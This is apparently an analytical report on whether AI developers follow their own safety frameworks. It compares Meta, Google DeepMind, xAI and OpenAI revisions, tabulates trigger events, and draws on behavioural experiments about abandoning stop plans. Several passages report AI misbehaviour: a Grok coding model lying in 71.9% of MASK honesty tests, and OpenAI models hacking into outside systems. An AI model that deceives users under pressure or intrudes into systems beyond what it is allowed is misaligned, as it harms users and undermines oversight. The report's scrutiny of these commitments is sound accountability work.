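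The reviewers judged that Google DeepMind had in effect voided its earlier commitments. SaferAI's comparison of versions 2.0 and 3.0 of the company's framework supports this judgment. Version 3.0 lets Google DeepMind justify releasing a model on the grounds that it adds little to the risk competitors' models already pose. It also replaces three named councils with an "appropriate governance function", so outsiders no longer know who would order a pause.

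Meta's change is the hardest to classify. Meta (2025) promised that if a model reached its critical risk level and safeguards couldn't reduce the risk, "we will stop development". In April 2026 the company replaced that document with its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which doesn't contain that sentence.

| | 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Heading for critical models | "Stop development" | "Develop with Mitigations" |
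| What makes a model critical | It would uniquely enable a listed attack, and safeguards can't prevent this | The same, or further development could substantially contribute to a listed scenario |
| When development may continue | Meta has identified adequate safeguards | Meta has put safeguards in place and confirmed that they reduce the risk to moderate or lower |
| Risks covered | Cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons | The same, plus loss of control over AI |

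The rules under the new heading are in some ways stricter than before, though the heading itself looks like a retreat. More models can count as critical, and, read literally, the rules still require Meta to stop developing a critical model until it has working safeguards. Meta even acknowledges in the new version that the security such a model needs is "functionally incompatible with continued active development". However, a table in the same document requires only that risks be "within acceptable levels", and Meta decides what is acceptable.

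Meta's 2025 promise also had an unusual provision that allowed the company to revise its threshold after a model crossed it. If a model could carry out a listed attack, Meta would pause and look for other obstacles to a catastrophe. If it found any, it would add new scenarios to the framework and rate the model again.

The reviewers are right that Meta deleted the sentence saying it would stop, but it is less clear that Meta dropped the obligation itself. The deletion is still a reason to think Meta is slightly less likely to stop, since a company that firmly intends to do so has no obvious reason to remove a sentence saying so.

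Meta announced the revision together with its new model, Muse Spark, in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). This fits the prediction that companies revise their plans when a new model is about to test them. But Meta reported that Muse Spark wasn't autonomous enough to pose a loss-of-control risk and that its safeguards were strong in every category tested. The announcement didn't give the model's risk level before safeguards. Meta has therefore had no known trigger event at the critical level, and it is unknown whether the company would have kept either version of the promise.

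None of the four companies has rejected the idea of pausing. The Future of Life Institute notes that Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed it in 2026, and that Google DeepMind's chief executive has said he would support a pause. All of them made this conditional on rivals in several countries stopping at the same time, as Tarn would in the earlier example. But the institute stopped collecting evidence before the summer, when OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some of their training without waiting for others. So we can't reliably predict that a company won't pause anything just because it has weakened its promise.

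### Google's Deep Think and xAI's honesty test

The best-documented disputes at other developers come from the Midas Project, the watchdog that accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework with GPT-5.3-Codex. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes two of them.

On 12 February 2026 Google released an updated version of Deep Think, a mode in which its Gemini models reason for longer. It scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework requires new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". Google told the Midas Project that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations therefore applied. When asked again, it said it had also run further safety evaluations, which it didn't publish. A week later it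 released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety documentation, and Gallagher infers that Deep Think had already been running on this newer model.

The inference is plausible but unproven. Longer reasoning can raise scores substantially, so part of the gap might have appeared even if the model had not changed. But Google's first answer was weak even if it was accurate, because the duty depends on performance, not on the underlying model. Its second answer is better, because if the extra evaluations covered the dangerous capabilities in the framework, Google may have done what it promised and failed only to show it.

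The framework's wording may also matter. According to the Future of Life Institute, version 3.1, which Google adopted that April, calls for a new assessment when the improvement could materially undermine the earlier justification of the risk. A higher score on abstract puzzles doesn't obviously meet that condition, but it does make the old results a less reliable guide to what the model can do in biology or hacking, which is presumably why the rule exists.

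xAI's case is simpler, because it involves a number. The company published a draft framework in February 2025 and a full version on 20 August, six months after the deadline it had accepted in Seoul. The full version set a limit on dishonesty, using a benchmark called MASK that measures how often a model lies under pressure. Gallagher describes the rule as forbidding xAI to deploy a model that lies more than 50% of the time. A week later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had a score of 71.9%. It explained that the limit didn't apply because the model was for coding.

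The Future of Life Institute's summary of the framework confirms that it had a numerical threshold for loss of control. xAI argued that coding models were exempt, which implied that the threshold applied to its other models. It might instead have argued that the number was only a guide, because the institute's reviewers found no procedure connecting a crossed threshold to a decision about release. The exemption is hard to justify, as Gallagher points out, because a model that acts on a computer can do more damage by deceiving its user than one that only chats.

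xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking with a reported figure of 49%. Gallagher calls this an honesty rate but also places it just below the threshold, so it is presumably the share of lies. If so, the model met the limit by one percentage point. That is compliance, though such a narrow margin gives little assurance that the model would pass a slightly different test.

In an earlier episode, xAI's draft framework contained thresholds for hacking ability. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* reports that Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded them. The final version of the framework, a month later, omitted them. The draft arguably didn't bind xAI, but the order of events is what one would expect if xAI changed its plan to suit its models. xAI also released Grok 4 without a model card, the usual summary of a model's test results, although it had committed to sharing such results.

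A precise promise makes a breach easier to detect, though it evidently doesn't prevent one. Outsiders could see within days that xAI had exceeded its numerical limit, but they are still arguing about when OpenAI specified a Critical standard.

### The known trigger events

The table lists the events that met, or arguably met, a condition in a developer's own plan. The last column shows whether the developer followed its plan, using the categories set out at the start of this report, which range from a missing test to full follow-through.

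| Developer and date | Plan in force | Result | Response | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Responsible Scaling Policy 2.2 | Couldn't rule out that Claude Opus 4 had crossed the weapons threshold | Released it with ASL-3 safeguards | Followed, after a late revision |
| xAI, July 2025 | Draft framework | Grok 4 exceeded the hacking thresholds | Released it, then dropped the thresholds | Revised after the result |
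| xAI, August 2025 | Risk Management Framework | Grok Code Fast 1 scored 71.9% for dishonesty, against a limit of 50% | Released it and called coding models exempt | Reinterpreted |
| OpenAI, February 2026 | Preparedness Framework 2 | Rated GPT-5.3-Codex High for cybersecurity | Released it without the disputed safeguards | Reinterpreted |
| Google DeepMind, February 2026 | Frontier Safety Framework 3.0 | Deep Think's reasoning score rose sharply | Relied on older evaluations and unpublished new ones | Test missing or unpublished |
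| OpenAI, July 2026 | Preparedness Framework 2 | Models hacked into outside systems | Paused some training but declared no Critical rating | Threshold not declared |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | Preparedness Framework 2 | Couldn't rule out Critical for Astra | Paused some work and delayed release | Followed in part |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 | Met the AI research threshold | Continued planned safety work, with no duty to pause | Revised before the trigger |

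Several of these labels are debatable. Google's case would move to full follow-through if its unpublished tests were thorough, and the July breach counts only if the models involved were at the Critical level. The table leaves out Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos and its training pause in August 2026, because its policy didn't call for either. It also leaves out other precautionary safeguards from 2025, which the *International AI Safety Report* describes only in general terms and which would probably add some successes. Companies without frameworks, such as DeepSeek and Mistral, can't be included because they have made no plan to compare their actions with.

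No company stopped all development of the model in question in any of the eight cases. This fits the theory, but the theory also predicts that companies will keep their less disruptive promises, and their record on those is poor. xAI could have retrained its coding model to lie less, and Google could have published new evaluations of Deep Think. Either step would probably have taken weeks at most. Companies made larger sacrifices when models had broken into real systems or looked able to, as Mowshowitz's way of reading frameworks would predict. A forecaster should therefore consider both how much a company would give up by following a rule and whether its leaders would worry about the result without the rule.

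### How much a small count can show

A perfect record over five trigger events is limited evidence that a developer is reliable, because one that breaks nearly half its promises could, with some luck, have the same record. Let *p* be the true rate at which a developer keeps such promises, and assume that the five cases are independent and equally hard. The chance of keeping all five is then *p*⁵, which is about 5% if *p* is 55% and smaller if *p* is lower. The one-sided 95% lower bound on *p* is therefore about 55%.

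| Record | 95% lower bound on the true rate |
|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 5% |
| 4 of 5 | 34% |
| 5 of 5 | 55% |
| 10 of 10 | 74% |
| 29 of 29 | 90% |
| 59 of 59 | 95% |

The lower bound is a pessimistic figure, not a best guess. After five successes out of five, a forecaster who began by treating every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely would give the next promise a 6 in 7 chance (86%) of being kept. But she couldn't be confident in that number, and she would need 59 successes without a failure to establish a rate of 95%. The table of trigger events has eight entries in about eighteen months, and at that pace the whole industry would take about eleven years to reach 59.

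The assumptions are also generous. Five decisions by the same chief executive aren't really independent, because whatever made the first one easy may have made the others easy. Such decisions are also seldom equally hard. If four of the five promises only required filters that the company had already built, then only one was hard to keep, and one success out of one gives a lower bound of 5%.

The same method also gives a 95% upper bound of about 47% on the rate of full follow-through, since developers followed through fully in one of the table's eight cases. These cases are nothing like a random sample, so the bound doesn't show that developers in general follow their plans less than half the time.

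### Triggers that outsiders never see

Outsiders learn of a trigger event when the company announces it, someone leaks it, or a watchdog finds a mismatch between published documents. These routes bias the record in different directions.

Suppose there have been 20 trigger events across the industry and companies followed their plans in 12 of them, a rate of 60%. If they announced ten of their successes and outsiders discovered two of the failures, the public record would be ten out of twelve, or 83%. If instead watchdogs found seven of the failures and only three of the successes attracted notice, the same conduct would produce a record of three out of ten, or 30%.

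The record is probably distorted in two ways. The Midas Project looks for violations, so its cases are nearly all failures. Companies choose what to announce, and they have more reason to announce a precautionary safeguard than to disclose that staff argued over a borderline result and decided it was harmless.

There is some evidence that such decisions come under pressure. Gallagher quotes Karnofsky's account of why Anthropic gave up its original policy, which he wrote had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Karnofsky added that he didn't think this had led Anthropic to make unreasonable calls. He may be right, but to check, outsiders would need to see the borderline cases, which companies are least likely to publish.

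When testing finishes late, a company can also miss the point at which its plan should take effect. OpenAI disclosed in the Future of Life Institute's survey that outside testing of one model finished only after the model had been broadly used inside the company. If the model had crossed a threshold during that period, the outside testers would have found out after the plan should have taken effect. OpenAI was the only company to disclose how its outside testing related to internal use, so the same thing may happen at other companies without the public knowing.

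Openness can make a company look worse. OpenAI and Anthropic account for five of the eight known trigger events, and they took the top two places in all three studies. They may have had more trigger events because their models are more capable, or they may have reported more of them. A rival that had as many alarming results but did not publish them would have an empty row in the table, which readers could mistake for a clean record.

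## Experiments on whether people stop when they planned to

Eight public trigger events are too few to show how reliably people carry out a plan to stop, and companies have some control over which ones become public. Experimenters avoid both problems because they record the plan, produce the bad news themselves and see every response. They can also compare a plan that people are free to abandon with one that a computer carries out. But they mostly study students and online volunteers with a few dollars at stake, who differ from AI companies in important ways.

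### Planning to stop after a loss

In *Dynamic Inconsistency in Risky Choice* (2023), Heimer, Iliewa and colleagues offered online volunteers fair bets that either doubled or lost a 50-cent stake. One group of 99 received $13 and could make up to 26 bets, deciding after each whether to continue. Another 99 first set limits on their total losses and winnings, and a computer stopped them when they reached either limit. A third group, of 97, could make only one bet.

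Of the people who set limits and then chose to bet, 84% planned to stop sooner if they were losing than if they were winning. On average, they planned to stop after losing $4.20 or winning $7.99. Among the people who decided as they went along, those who had lost their first bet were 19 to 27 percentage points more likely to continue in rounds two through six than those who had won it. The first group's limits implied that people who lost their first bet would instead be 3 to 12 points less likely to continue.

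A two-bet example from the same paper helps explain the reversal. Suppose a woman can bet $10 on a coin toss and then, if she likes, another $10 on a second toss. She plans to stop if she loses the first toss and bet again if she wins.

| First toss | If she follows her plan | If she does the reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Wins | Ends with +$20 or 0 (25% each) | Ends with +$10 (50%) |
| Loses | Ends with −$10 (50%) | Ends with 0 or −$20 (25% each) |

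Both columns average zero, but the plan offers a small chance of a large win and the reverse offers a small chance of a large loss. People tend to give small chances too much weight. They also tend to feel the second $10 they win or lose less strongly than the first.

As an invented example, suppose winning or losing $10 counts for 10 points to her, and winning or losing $20 counts for 18. A 25% chance feels to her like 30%, and a 50% chance feels like 50%. Before the first toss, her plan is worth 0.3 × 18 − 0.5 × 10 = 0.4 points, so she accepts the bet. If she wins, stopping is worth 10 and betting again is worth 0.5 × 18 = 9, so she stops. If she loses, stopping is worth −10 and betting again is worth 0.5 × −18 = −9, so she bets again.

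She breaks her plan whichever way the coin lands, though she has learned nothing about the coin that could justify the change. Unlike Tarn, she has no rivals and has gained nothing from being believed.

If she had foreseen this, she would have valued the bets at 0.5 × 10 − 0.3 × 18 = −0.4 points and refused to start. Some volunteers do seem to have foreseen it, since about 95% of those with binding limits agreed to make the first bet, compared with 82% of those who had to rely on themselves to stop.

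A further experiment, with 149 people, shows individuals breaking their own plans, which the earlier comparison between different people couldn't show. Everyone set limits and then learned whether the limits were binding. Of the people with non-binding limits who reached one, 81% kept betting. Some had reached their winning limit, so they weren't all chasing losses. Yet people with non-binding limits had been about as willing to start betting as people with binding ones. Heimer and colleagues call this an "illusion of commitment", because the volunteers seem to have expected a plan to restrain them when it mostly didn't.

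The wording of the question also mattered. In another experiment, 160 people made the first bet and then stated the most they were willing to lose or win overall, instead of deciding whether to bet again. Their options were the same, but their answers returned to the original pattern of stopping sooner after losses. A committee that asks "how much harm would we accept in total?" might decide differently from one that asks "shall we continue?", though nobody has tested this on a committee.

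### The same reversal among traders

Heimer and colleagues also studied 187,521 customers of an online broker, who mostly bet on movements in exchange rates. The broker required a loss limit and a gain limit for each trade, and closed the trade automatically if it reached either one. Customers could move the limits or close the trade themselves at any time.

The traders' plans leaned the same way as the volunteers', though much less strongly. Forty-six percent of traders usually set the loss limit closer to the purchase price than the gain limit, 32% usually did the opposite, and the rest usually kept the broker's default of equal distances. Excluding trades with equal limits and allowing for borrowed money, the median trade opened with the gain limit 3.9 percentage points further from the purchase price than the loss limit, but by the time it closed, the loss limit was 5.5 points further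 away. When a trade was losing money, traders most often responded by moving the loss limit further away.

Unlike coin tosses, prices carry information, so some traders may have had good reasons to change their minds. But half the trades lasted less than four hours, which left little time for important news to arrive. The traders also used real money, so the small stakes in the laboratory probably don't explain the whole reversal.

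### Selling by default

A person might break a plan because she forgot it or because she no longer wants to follow it. Fischbacher, Hoffmann and Schudy (2016), in *The causal effect of stop-loss and take-gain orders on the disposition effect*, ran an experiment that helps separate these explanations. The disposition effect is investors' tendency to sell assets that have risen and keep those that have fallen. Researchers measure it as the share of available gains that an investor realizes by selling, minus the share of available losses that she realizes.

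At the University of Konstanz, 72 participants traded six imaginary assets for about thirty rounds. In each round an asset rose by 6% or fell by 5%. Each asset had its own fixed chance of rising, which the participants didn't know. An asset that had fallen a lot probably had a low chance of rising, so a sensible investor would have sold it.

One group traded freely. A second group set price limits at which the computer would sell. The third group set the same kind of limits, but when the price reached a limit, the computer only reminded them of their plan.

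| | Share of gains taken | Share of losses taken | Disposition effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limits | 14.1% | 5.9% | 8.2 points |
| Limits with automatic sale | 14.6% | 25.2% | −10.6 points |
| Limits with a reminder | 13.8% | 5.0% | 8.8 points |

Automatic sales made participants about four times as likely to accept a loss, and reminders made no detectable difference. The main problem was therefore that participants decided against their plans, not that they forgot them.

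The automatic limits weren't strictly binding. Participants could change them in any round, and after a sale they could immediately buy the asset back at the same price. The only difference from a reminder was what happened if an investor did nothing. With a reminder she kept the losing asset, while with an automatic limit the computer sold it. In an earlier experiment by Weber and Camerer, which Fischbacher and colleagues built on, the computer sold everything at the start of each period. Investors could have bought back the assets they had lost money on, but they didn't.

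These groups were small, and the reminder group took part in a separate session, so the comparison with it wasn't fully randomised. Seven of the 22 people analysed in the automatic-sale group never set a limit. Their disposition effect averaged −7.8 points, not far from the −12.4 points of those who used both limits. The similarity may be chance, but it leaves some doubt that automatic sales explain the entire difference.

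The broker's limits also closed trades automatically, but customers got around this by moving the limits. Every customer had to set limits, so nobody knows how much worse they would have done without them. An automatic stop seems to help people who would otherwise put off a painful decision, but it won't stop someone who is determined to continue and can change the setting.

### Managers with a failing product

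Escalation of commitment means persisting with a course of action after bad news about it. *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain* (Boulding, Morgan and Staelin, 1997) describes experiments in which senior executives had to decide whether to continue with a failing new product. The executives were strongly biased towards continuing, and they distorted the information they received so that the product looked more successful than it was.

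Boulding and colleagues then tested five remedies. Giving executives better information did little, perhaps because they could distort that too. Having them commit at launch to their own stopping rule also did little. The most effective remedies were giving them a stopping rule that had already been set for them and bringing in a new decision maker. This is discouraging for safety frameworks, since AI developers write their own stopping rules and the people who built a model usually decide what to do with it.

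Simonson and Staw (1992), an earlier laboratory study, compared several ways of reducing escalation and found that setting minimum targets in advance was among the three most effective. Boulding and colleagues acknowledged that this differs from their own, less favourable result for self-set rules. Their participants were senior executives, which makes their result somewhat more relevant to companies but does not resolve the disagreement.

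In one experiment, having a stopping rule seems to have made people more willing to continue. Liang (2021), in *The goal is attainable*, gave 128 business students a case about a company that makes car valves. Some of them learned that the new valve had to hold at least 25% of the market. After two years its share had fallen to 23.75%. Of the students who knew about the minimum, 72.6% chose to continue despite it, compared with 50.8% of those who didn't know.

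Liang attributes this to students treating the minimum as a target. Students who had the minimum saw a product that had nearly reached its goal, and they rated its performance as less bad than did students without one, who compared the valve's sales with the company's original, much higher hopes. In a second experiment, 129 students considered a product with 9.5% of the market. Some had read a rule that the company should end the project if its share was below 10%. Of these, 60% continued anyway, compared with 42.9% of the others, though the difference was only marginally significant.

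Both experiments tested results just past the limit, so they don't show that rules fail when a result is far beyond it. But AI evaluations also produce results close to the limit, such as METR's estimate of Anthropic's research speed-up. Developers also set early alarms well short of the real danger, as Tarn did, and a manager could easily come to think a model that has only just set one off is nearly safe.

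In Liang's first experiment, putting someone new in charge made students less likely to continue with a product only when there was no rule. Without the rule, about two-thirds of the students who had launched the product themselves continued with it, compared with 35.5% of those who had taken it over from someone else. With the rule, 76.7% of those who had launched it and 68.8% of those who had taken it over continued, and the difference wasn't significant.

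Managers may also find the newest products hardest to give up. Schmidt (1996) studied 285 business people and found that they were generally more committed to a failing project if they were personally responsible for it or if the product was highly innovative. A company's most advanced AI model usually meets both conditions.

Not every study finds escalation. *Escalation Bias* (Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek, 1993) tested whether 365 participants making decisions about advertising and product design preferred to reinvest in projects that were doing badly over ones that were doing well. It found little sign that they did.

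Stopping was the right choice in all the earlier studies of these remedies, according to *A critical evaluation of different interventions against escalation of commitment*, a project description from the Deutsche Forschungsgemeinschaft, Germany's main research funder. A remedy that simply made people timid would therefore have looked like a success. A good rule for AI has to stop dangerous models and let harmless ones through, and an experiment in which every project should be stopped can't test whether a rule does both.

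### Why if-then plans often work

Psychologists call plans of the form "if X happens, I will do Y" implementation intentions. In a 2024 meta-analysis of 642 tests, Sheeran, Listrom and Gollwitzer found that making such plans makes people more likely to follow through. These plans aren't binding, and they have the same form as the promises in safety frameworks.

Such a plan seems to work by making the situation in the "if" part easier to notice and the response more automatic. Someone who decides to take her pills when she sits down to breakfast doesn't have to remember them at some unspecified time in the morning, and she still wants to take them when breakfast comes. The bettors in the coin-toss experiment also had specific plans, such as stopping once they were $4 down, but when the time came, most of those who were free to continue no longer wanted to stop and kept betting.

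A few studies test if-then plans on people who are reluctant to stop. *Implementation Intentions and Disengagement from a Failing Course of Action* (Henderson, Gollwitzer and Oettingen, 2007) compared plans to change course after a failure with plans to reflect on whether the current course was still appropriate. In the first study, when the failure followed earlier bad experiences, people with either kind of plan were more likely to give up the failing course.

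If-then plans can help groups as well. In *Attenuating the Escalation of Commitment to a Faltering Project in Decision-Making Groups*, Wieber, Thürmer and Gollwitzer had groups plan to look at a project as a neutral observer would. A goal of making the best possible investment decisions curbed escalation only when groups added this plan.

Plans of this kind can therefore help people remember and sometimes also change what they decide, especially if the plan tells them to step back and reassess. But the case for them is strongest when people are still willing to act but might forget, hesitate or get distracted. Anthropic's lapse with its contractors' classifiers looks like such a failure, and a more specific plan for checking them might well have helped. xAI's exemption for its coding model was different, because the company knew that the model exceeded its limit. A clearer reminder would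 probably have achieved as little there as it did in Konstanz.

### From small bets to an AI company

A company facing an alarming evaluation isn't in quite the same position as any of these participants. Liang's valve was selling badly, but an alarming model is likely to sell well, so its developer has less need to defend a failure and more sales to lose by stopping. Managers may still feel a need to justify themselves, for example if they have assured governments that their safeguards would be ready in time.

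Stopping is harder for an AI developer than for a volunteer in a betting experiment. Nobody else takes the bets a volunteer declines, and she bears the whole loss if she ignores her plan. When a developer stops, competitors can take up the work, and if it ignores its plan, other people bear part of the loss. The size of the stakes could matter in either direction, because people probably think more carefully about billions of dollars than about 50 cents, but they also have more to gain by finding an excuse to continue.

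On the other hand, developers have better reasons than bettors to change their plans. They may learn from further tests that they chose a threshold badly, whereas bettors learn nothing from a coin toss. The share of bettors who exceeded their limits (81%) is therefore not an estimate of how often developers will break their promises.

Unlike the solitary bettor, a chief executive also has a board, lawyers and safety staff who can remind them of the plan, resign over a breach or publicise it. But groups escalate their commitment too, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic brings in a new decision maker after an alarming test result, although doing so was one of the two remedies that worked best on Boulding's executives.

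The illusion of commitment may matter even more for the people who rely on a framework than for those who wrote it. Heimer and colleagues give the example of a European rule that makes brokers tell clients when their portfolio has lost 10% since the start of the quarter. They suspect that most clients will ignore the notice, and that some will take bigger risks because they expect it to protect them. Similarly, a government that believes a developer will halt at a dangerous level may allow work that it would otherwise restrict. If the developer then continues, the public could be worse off than if the developer had never promised to halt. The experiments did not test this, because they measured only whether people would risk their own money.

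The finding about defaults is the easiest to apply. A developer can arrange for work to stop unless someone acts, even though it can't hand the whole decision to a computer. Staff access to a new model could expire every week unless a safety team renewed it, or a training run could end at a set point unless two named people signed to continue it. OpenAI's thirty-minute rule for serious alarms already works this way. A chief executive could still override such a rule, much as the traders moved their limits. Requiring the company to report each override to someone outside would at least make it harder to continue unnoticed.

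## What patients and scientists said before a test result and did after it

Patients facing a serious diagnosis have much more at stake than the bettors and business students in these experiments. Several medical studies have compared what people say they would do after a bad result with what patients choose. These comparisons show how far an answer given in advance predicts a decision. None of the choices below is right for everybody.

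### Different people before and after a diagnosis

*Decision Making Following a Prenatal Diagnosis of Down Syndrome* (Choi, van Riper and Thoyre, 2012) reviewed 11 studies of whether women would end or continue a pregnancy after such a diagnosis.

| Who answered | Situation | Share choosing termination |
|---|---|---|
| Prospective parents from the general population | Imagining a diagnosis | 23–33% |
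| Pregnant women at raised risk | Imagining a diagnosis | 46–86% |
| Women with a diagnosis | Making the decision | 89–97% |

Each row describes different women, so the last column does not show the same women changing their minds as the result came closer. A firm diagnosis before birth requires a test that many women decline, and a woman who already knows she would continue the pregnancy has less reason to take it.

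Selection of this kind alone could produce most of the gap. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 300 of 1,000 women would choose termination, the other 700 would not, and nobody changes her mind. If 90% of the 300 and 5% of the 700 take the test, then 270 of the 305 women tested, or 89%, would choose termination. But some women take the test to prepare for the birth. If 30% of the 700 did so, the share would be only 56%, and something else would have to explain the rest of the gap. We can't tell from the three rows which case is closer to the truth.

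The figure in the last row also depends on where researchers collect their data. A review of 24 American studies, *Prenatal diagnosis of Down syndrome* (2012), found an average termination rate of 85% in studies based in hospitals but 67% in those that covered a whole population. It also found signs that the rate had fallen in recent years.

People answering a hypothetical question may overlook details that would matter in a real decision. In *The Role of Genetic Counseling in the Elective Termination of Pregnancies*, Roberts, Stough and Parrish surveyed 69 women whose screening had shown a raised risk of a disability. Most expected to choose termination if a test was positive, and their answers did not differ between Down syndrome and spina bifida, although the conditions are very different. The women may have considered both and reached the same view, or they may have been answering a general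 question about disability, because neither condition had yet been diagnosed in their own pregnancy.

The same problem affects the 2023 survey that asked specialists about pausing AI development. Hardly any of the respondents later had to decide whether to stop work on a model like Astra, so the difference between their answers and what the companies did in 2026 is poor evidence that anyone changed their mind.

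In *Attitudes to chemotherapy*, Slevin, Stubbs and colleagues (1990) asked cancer patients, doctors, cancer nurses and a matched group of people without cancer how much benefit would make chemotherapy worth its side effects. The patients would accept harsh treatment for a much smaller benefit than the matched group would.

This comparison is better than the prenatal one because the two groups were matched in some respects. But it still compares different people, and patients who had already turned down treatment were probably less likely to take part. Slevin and colleagues gave half the patients the questionnaire again three months after treatment began. The second set of answers can show whether treatment changed patients' views, but not what they would have said before they were ill.

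People who had received the bad news were more willing to choose a drastic response than people who only imagined it. If the differences do partly reflect changes of mind, this is the opposite of the usual worry about AI developers, which is that they will promise a drastic response and then avoid it. It would also mean that people don't always become less willing to take drastic action once a result arrives. Presumably it depends on which option the result has made more attractive.

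### Following the same people

A study can avoid the selection problem by asking people what they intend to do and then tracking what they do. *Utilization of prenatal diagnosis for cystic fibrosis over the past seven years* (1994) did this with 37 couples who had one child with cystic fibrosis, an inherited disease that damages the lungs. Nineteen couples (51%) said they would certainly or probably use prenatal testing in another pregnancy. Over the next seven years, 18 of the 37 couples had a total of 24 pregnancies. They arranged testing for five of the 24 pregnancies and went through with it for four (17%).

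The difference between 51% and 17% may well reflect a large gap between intention and conduct, but the first figure is a share of couples and the second is a share of pregnancies. Eighteen couples had rejected testing at the start, so in principle every pregnancy could have been theirs. That is very unlikely, but couples who were relaxed about testing may have been more willing to have another child. Measuring follow-through properly requires matching each couple's answer to what that couple did.

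Among the couples who rejected testing, the most common reason was fear of a conflict they couldn't resolve if the fetus turned out to be affected. An AI developer can likewise put off a test to avoid a result that would force a decision.

Other patients were much more consistent. Certain mutations in the BRCA1 and BRCA2 genes greatly raise a woman's risk of breast and ovarian cancer. Some carriers have their breasts removed as a precaution, while others rely on regular screening. Contemporary OB/GYN's *Most women make mastectomy decision early* describes research by Sandra van Dijk and colleagues, who questioned 338 women before a BRCA test and for up to nine months after it. Before the test, 90% preferred either surgery or screening, and most of them kept that preference. It was closely linked to how much regret a woman expected to feel if she later developed breast cancer.

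This is encouraging, because the surgery is serious. However, only 80 of the 338 women turned out to have a mutation, and the others never had to act on their preference in the same way. A stable preference also doesn't show that a woman will have the operation. *Prophylactic and Therapeutic Breast Conservation in BRCA1/2 Mutation Carriers* mentions an early study in which two of 12 healthy carriers intended to have their breasts removed. Neither had done so a month after the test, but a month is too short to tell a delay from a change of mind. In another small group, of 37 carriers, none had had the operation after two years, though some were still strongly considering it. Anyone scoring an AI company's promises has the same difficulty telling a delay from a change of mind when the company keeps saying its safeguards are nearly ready.

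What people said and did could also match for one response but not for another. In *Preferences for breast cancer risk reduction among BRCA1/BRCA2 mutation carriers*, 49% of the women had had a mastectomy, and 70% either had had one or expected to, which was close to the share who said they would choose it if they were deciding again. But these women were partly judging a choice they had already made, so they had a reason to endorse it.

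Many more of the same women chose a preventive medicine such as tamoxifen in hypothetical questions than the 5.5% who had ever taken one. When the researchers asked why they hadn't taken one, 52% said their doctor hadn't recommended it, and 39% were worried about side effects. The first reason has little to do with willpower, because the researchers had presented the medicine as an option and many of the women's doctors had not. A safety framework has the same weakness if it lists a possible response but gives nobody the job of proposing it when the result comes in.

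### Psychologists who predicted their own reactions

The best evidence that people can predict how they will respond to a result comes from psychology. In *Psychologists Substantially (But Insufficiently) Update Their Beliefs After Replication Evidence*, McDiarmid (2021) tested whether psychologists change their minds when other laboratories repeat a famous experiment on a much larger scale. One original study of 180 people, for example, had found that Americans were more likely than people in Hong Kong to place a rich person in the north of an imaginary city. The replication was due to have about 2,350 participants.

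Each psychologist read about three such studies before the replication results were public. They estimated the size of each effect and the probability that it was more than trivial, which McDiarmid defined as a difference of more than a tenth of a standard deviation between groups. Some then read the plan for the replication and said what they would believe after each of six possible results. A year or more later, McDiarmid showed them the real results, without reminding them of their earlier answers, and asked again. The analysis covers 1,096 people.

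McDiarmid also calculated what each person should have believed if they trusted the replication, by averaging their original estimate with the replication result and giving more weight to the more precise one. For example, a psychologist might guess that an effect is 0.25 standard deviations and be 85% sure that it is more than trivial. The replication then finds an effect of 0.05, with a standard error of 0.05. Her original belief has a standard deviation of 0.145, about three times the replication's standard error. Weights are inversely proportional to the square of the spread, so the replication gets about 89% of the weight. Her best guess should fall to 0.07, and her confidence that the effect is more than trivial should fall from 85% to 27%.

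| Average confidence that the effect is real | Before the replication | Predicted | Actual | Bayesian standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When the result should lower confidence | 63% | 31% | 28% | 5% |
| When the result should raise confidence | 68% | 70% | 80% | 97% |

After seeing results that counted against an effect, the psychologists lowered their confidence in it by 35 percentage points, having predicted a fall of about 32. That prediction was far closer than any in the betting experiments. They were worse at predicting their response to good news, expecting a rise of two points when their confidence rose by 12. UC Merced's *Smaldino Studies Change in Psychologists’ Beliefs in New Study* (2021), which covers the version published in a journal, says that psychologists were good at predicting how their beliefs would change. McDiarmid's figures support this for disappointing results,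 at least on average, though individuals could still have predicted too large or too small a change.

The psychologists also didn't seem to make excuses. McDiarmid found almost no sign that those who had believed in an effect judged the replication's methods more harshly once it failed. Among people who started out equally confident, those who most wanted the effect to be real gave it up only slightly less readily. The participants may have guessed that the study was about changing one's mind and tried to look open to it, so they were perhaps a little less stubborn than usual.

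Yet the psychologists changed their confidence only about 60% as much as the Bayesian standard required after bad news, and about 40% as much after good news. The standard may be too strict, since a psychologist could reasonably suspect that the replication had tested something slightly different. But McDiarmid also looked at just the replications that psychologists had given the highest possible marks for quality and similarity to the original. When those replications should have lowered confidence, the psychologists' confidence afterward still averaged 17%, compared with the standard's 4%.

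Researchers also seem to underrate mixed results. In *How do psychology researchers interpret the results of multiple replication studies?*, van den Akker, Wicherts and colleagues (2023) showed psychology researchers the results of four experiments on one theory. Many underestimated the support for the theory when only some of the four results were statistically significant. (The original abstract said "overestimate", which van den Akker, Wicherts and colleagues (2025) changed to "underestimate" in *Correction*.) Mixed results can be strong evidence. For example, if each experiment has a 5% chance of a significant result when the theory is false and a 50% chance when it is true, exactly two significant results out of four are about 28 times as likely if the theory is true. A developer whose model fails two of four safety tests could make the same mistake by assuming that the two passes cancel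 out the two failures.

People can therefore predict their own reactions accurately and still react too little. Suppose a laboratory had a rule that it would drop any effect in which its confidence fell below 20%. After a typical failed replication, Bayesian updating would put confidence below that threshold, but the average psychologist, at 28%, would sincerely report that the condition hadn't been met. A framework that depends on leaders judging a risk to be unacceptable has this weakness even if the leaders are honest, and one that depends on a test score has it to a lesser degree.

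### Why the psychologists did better

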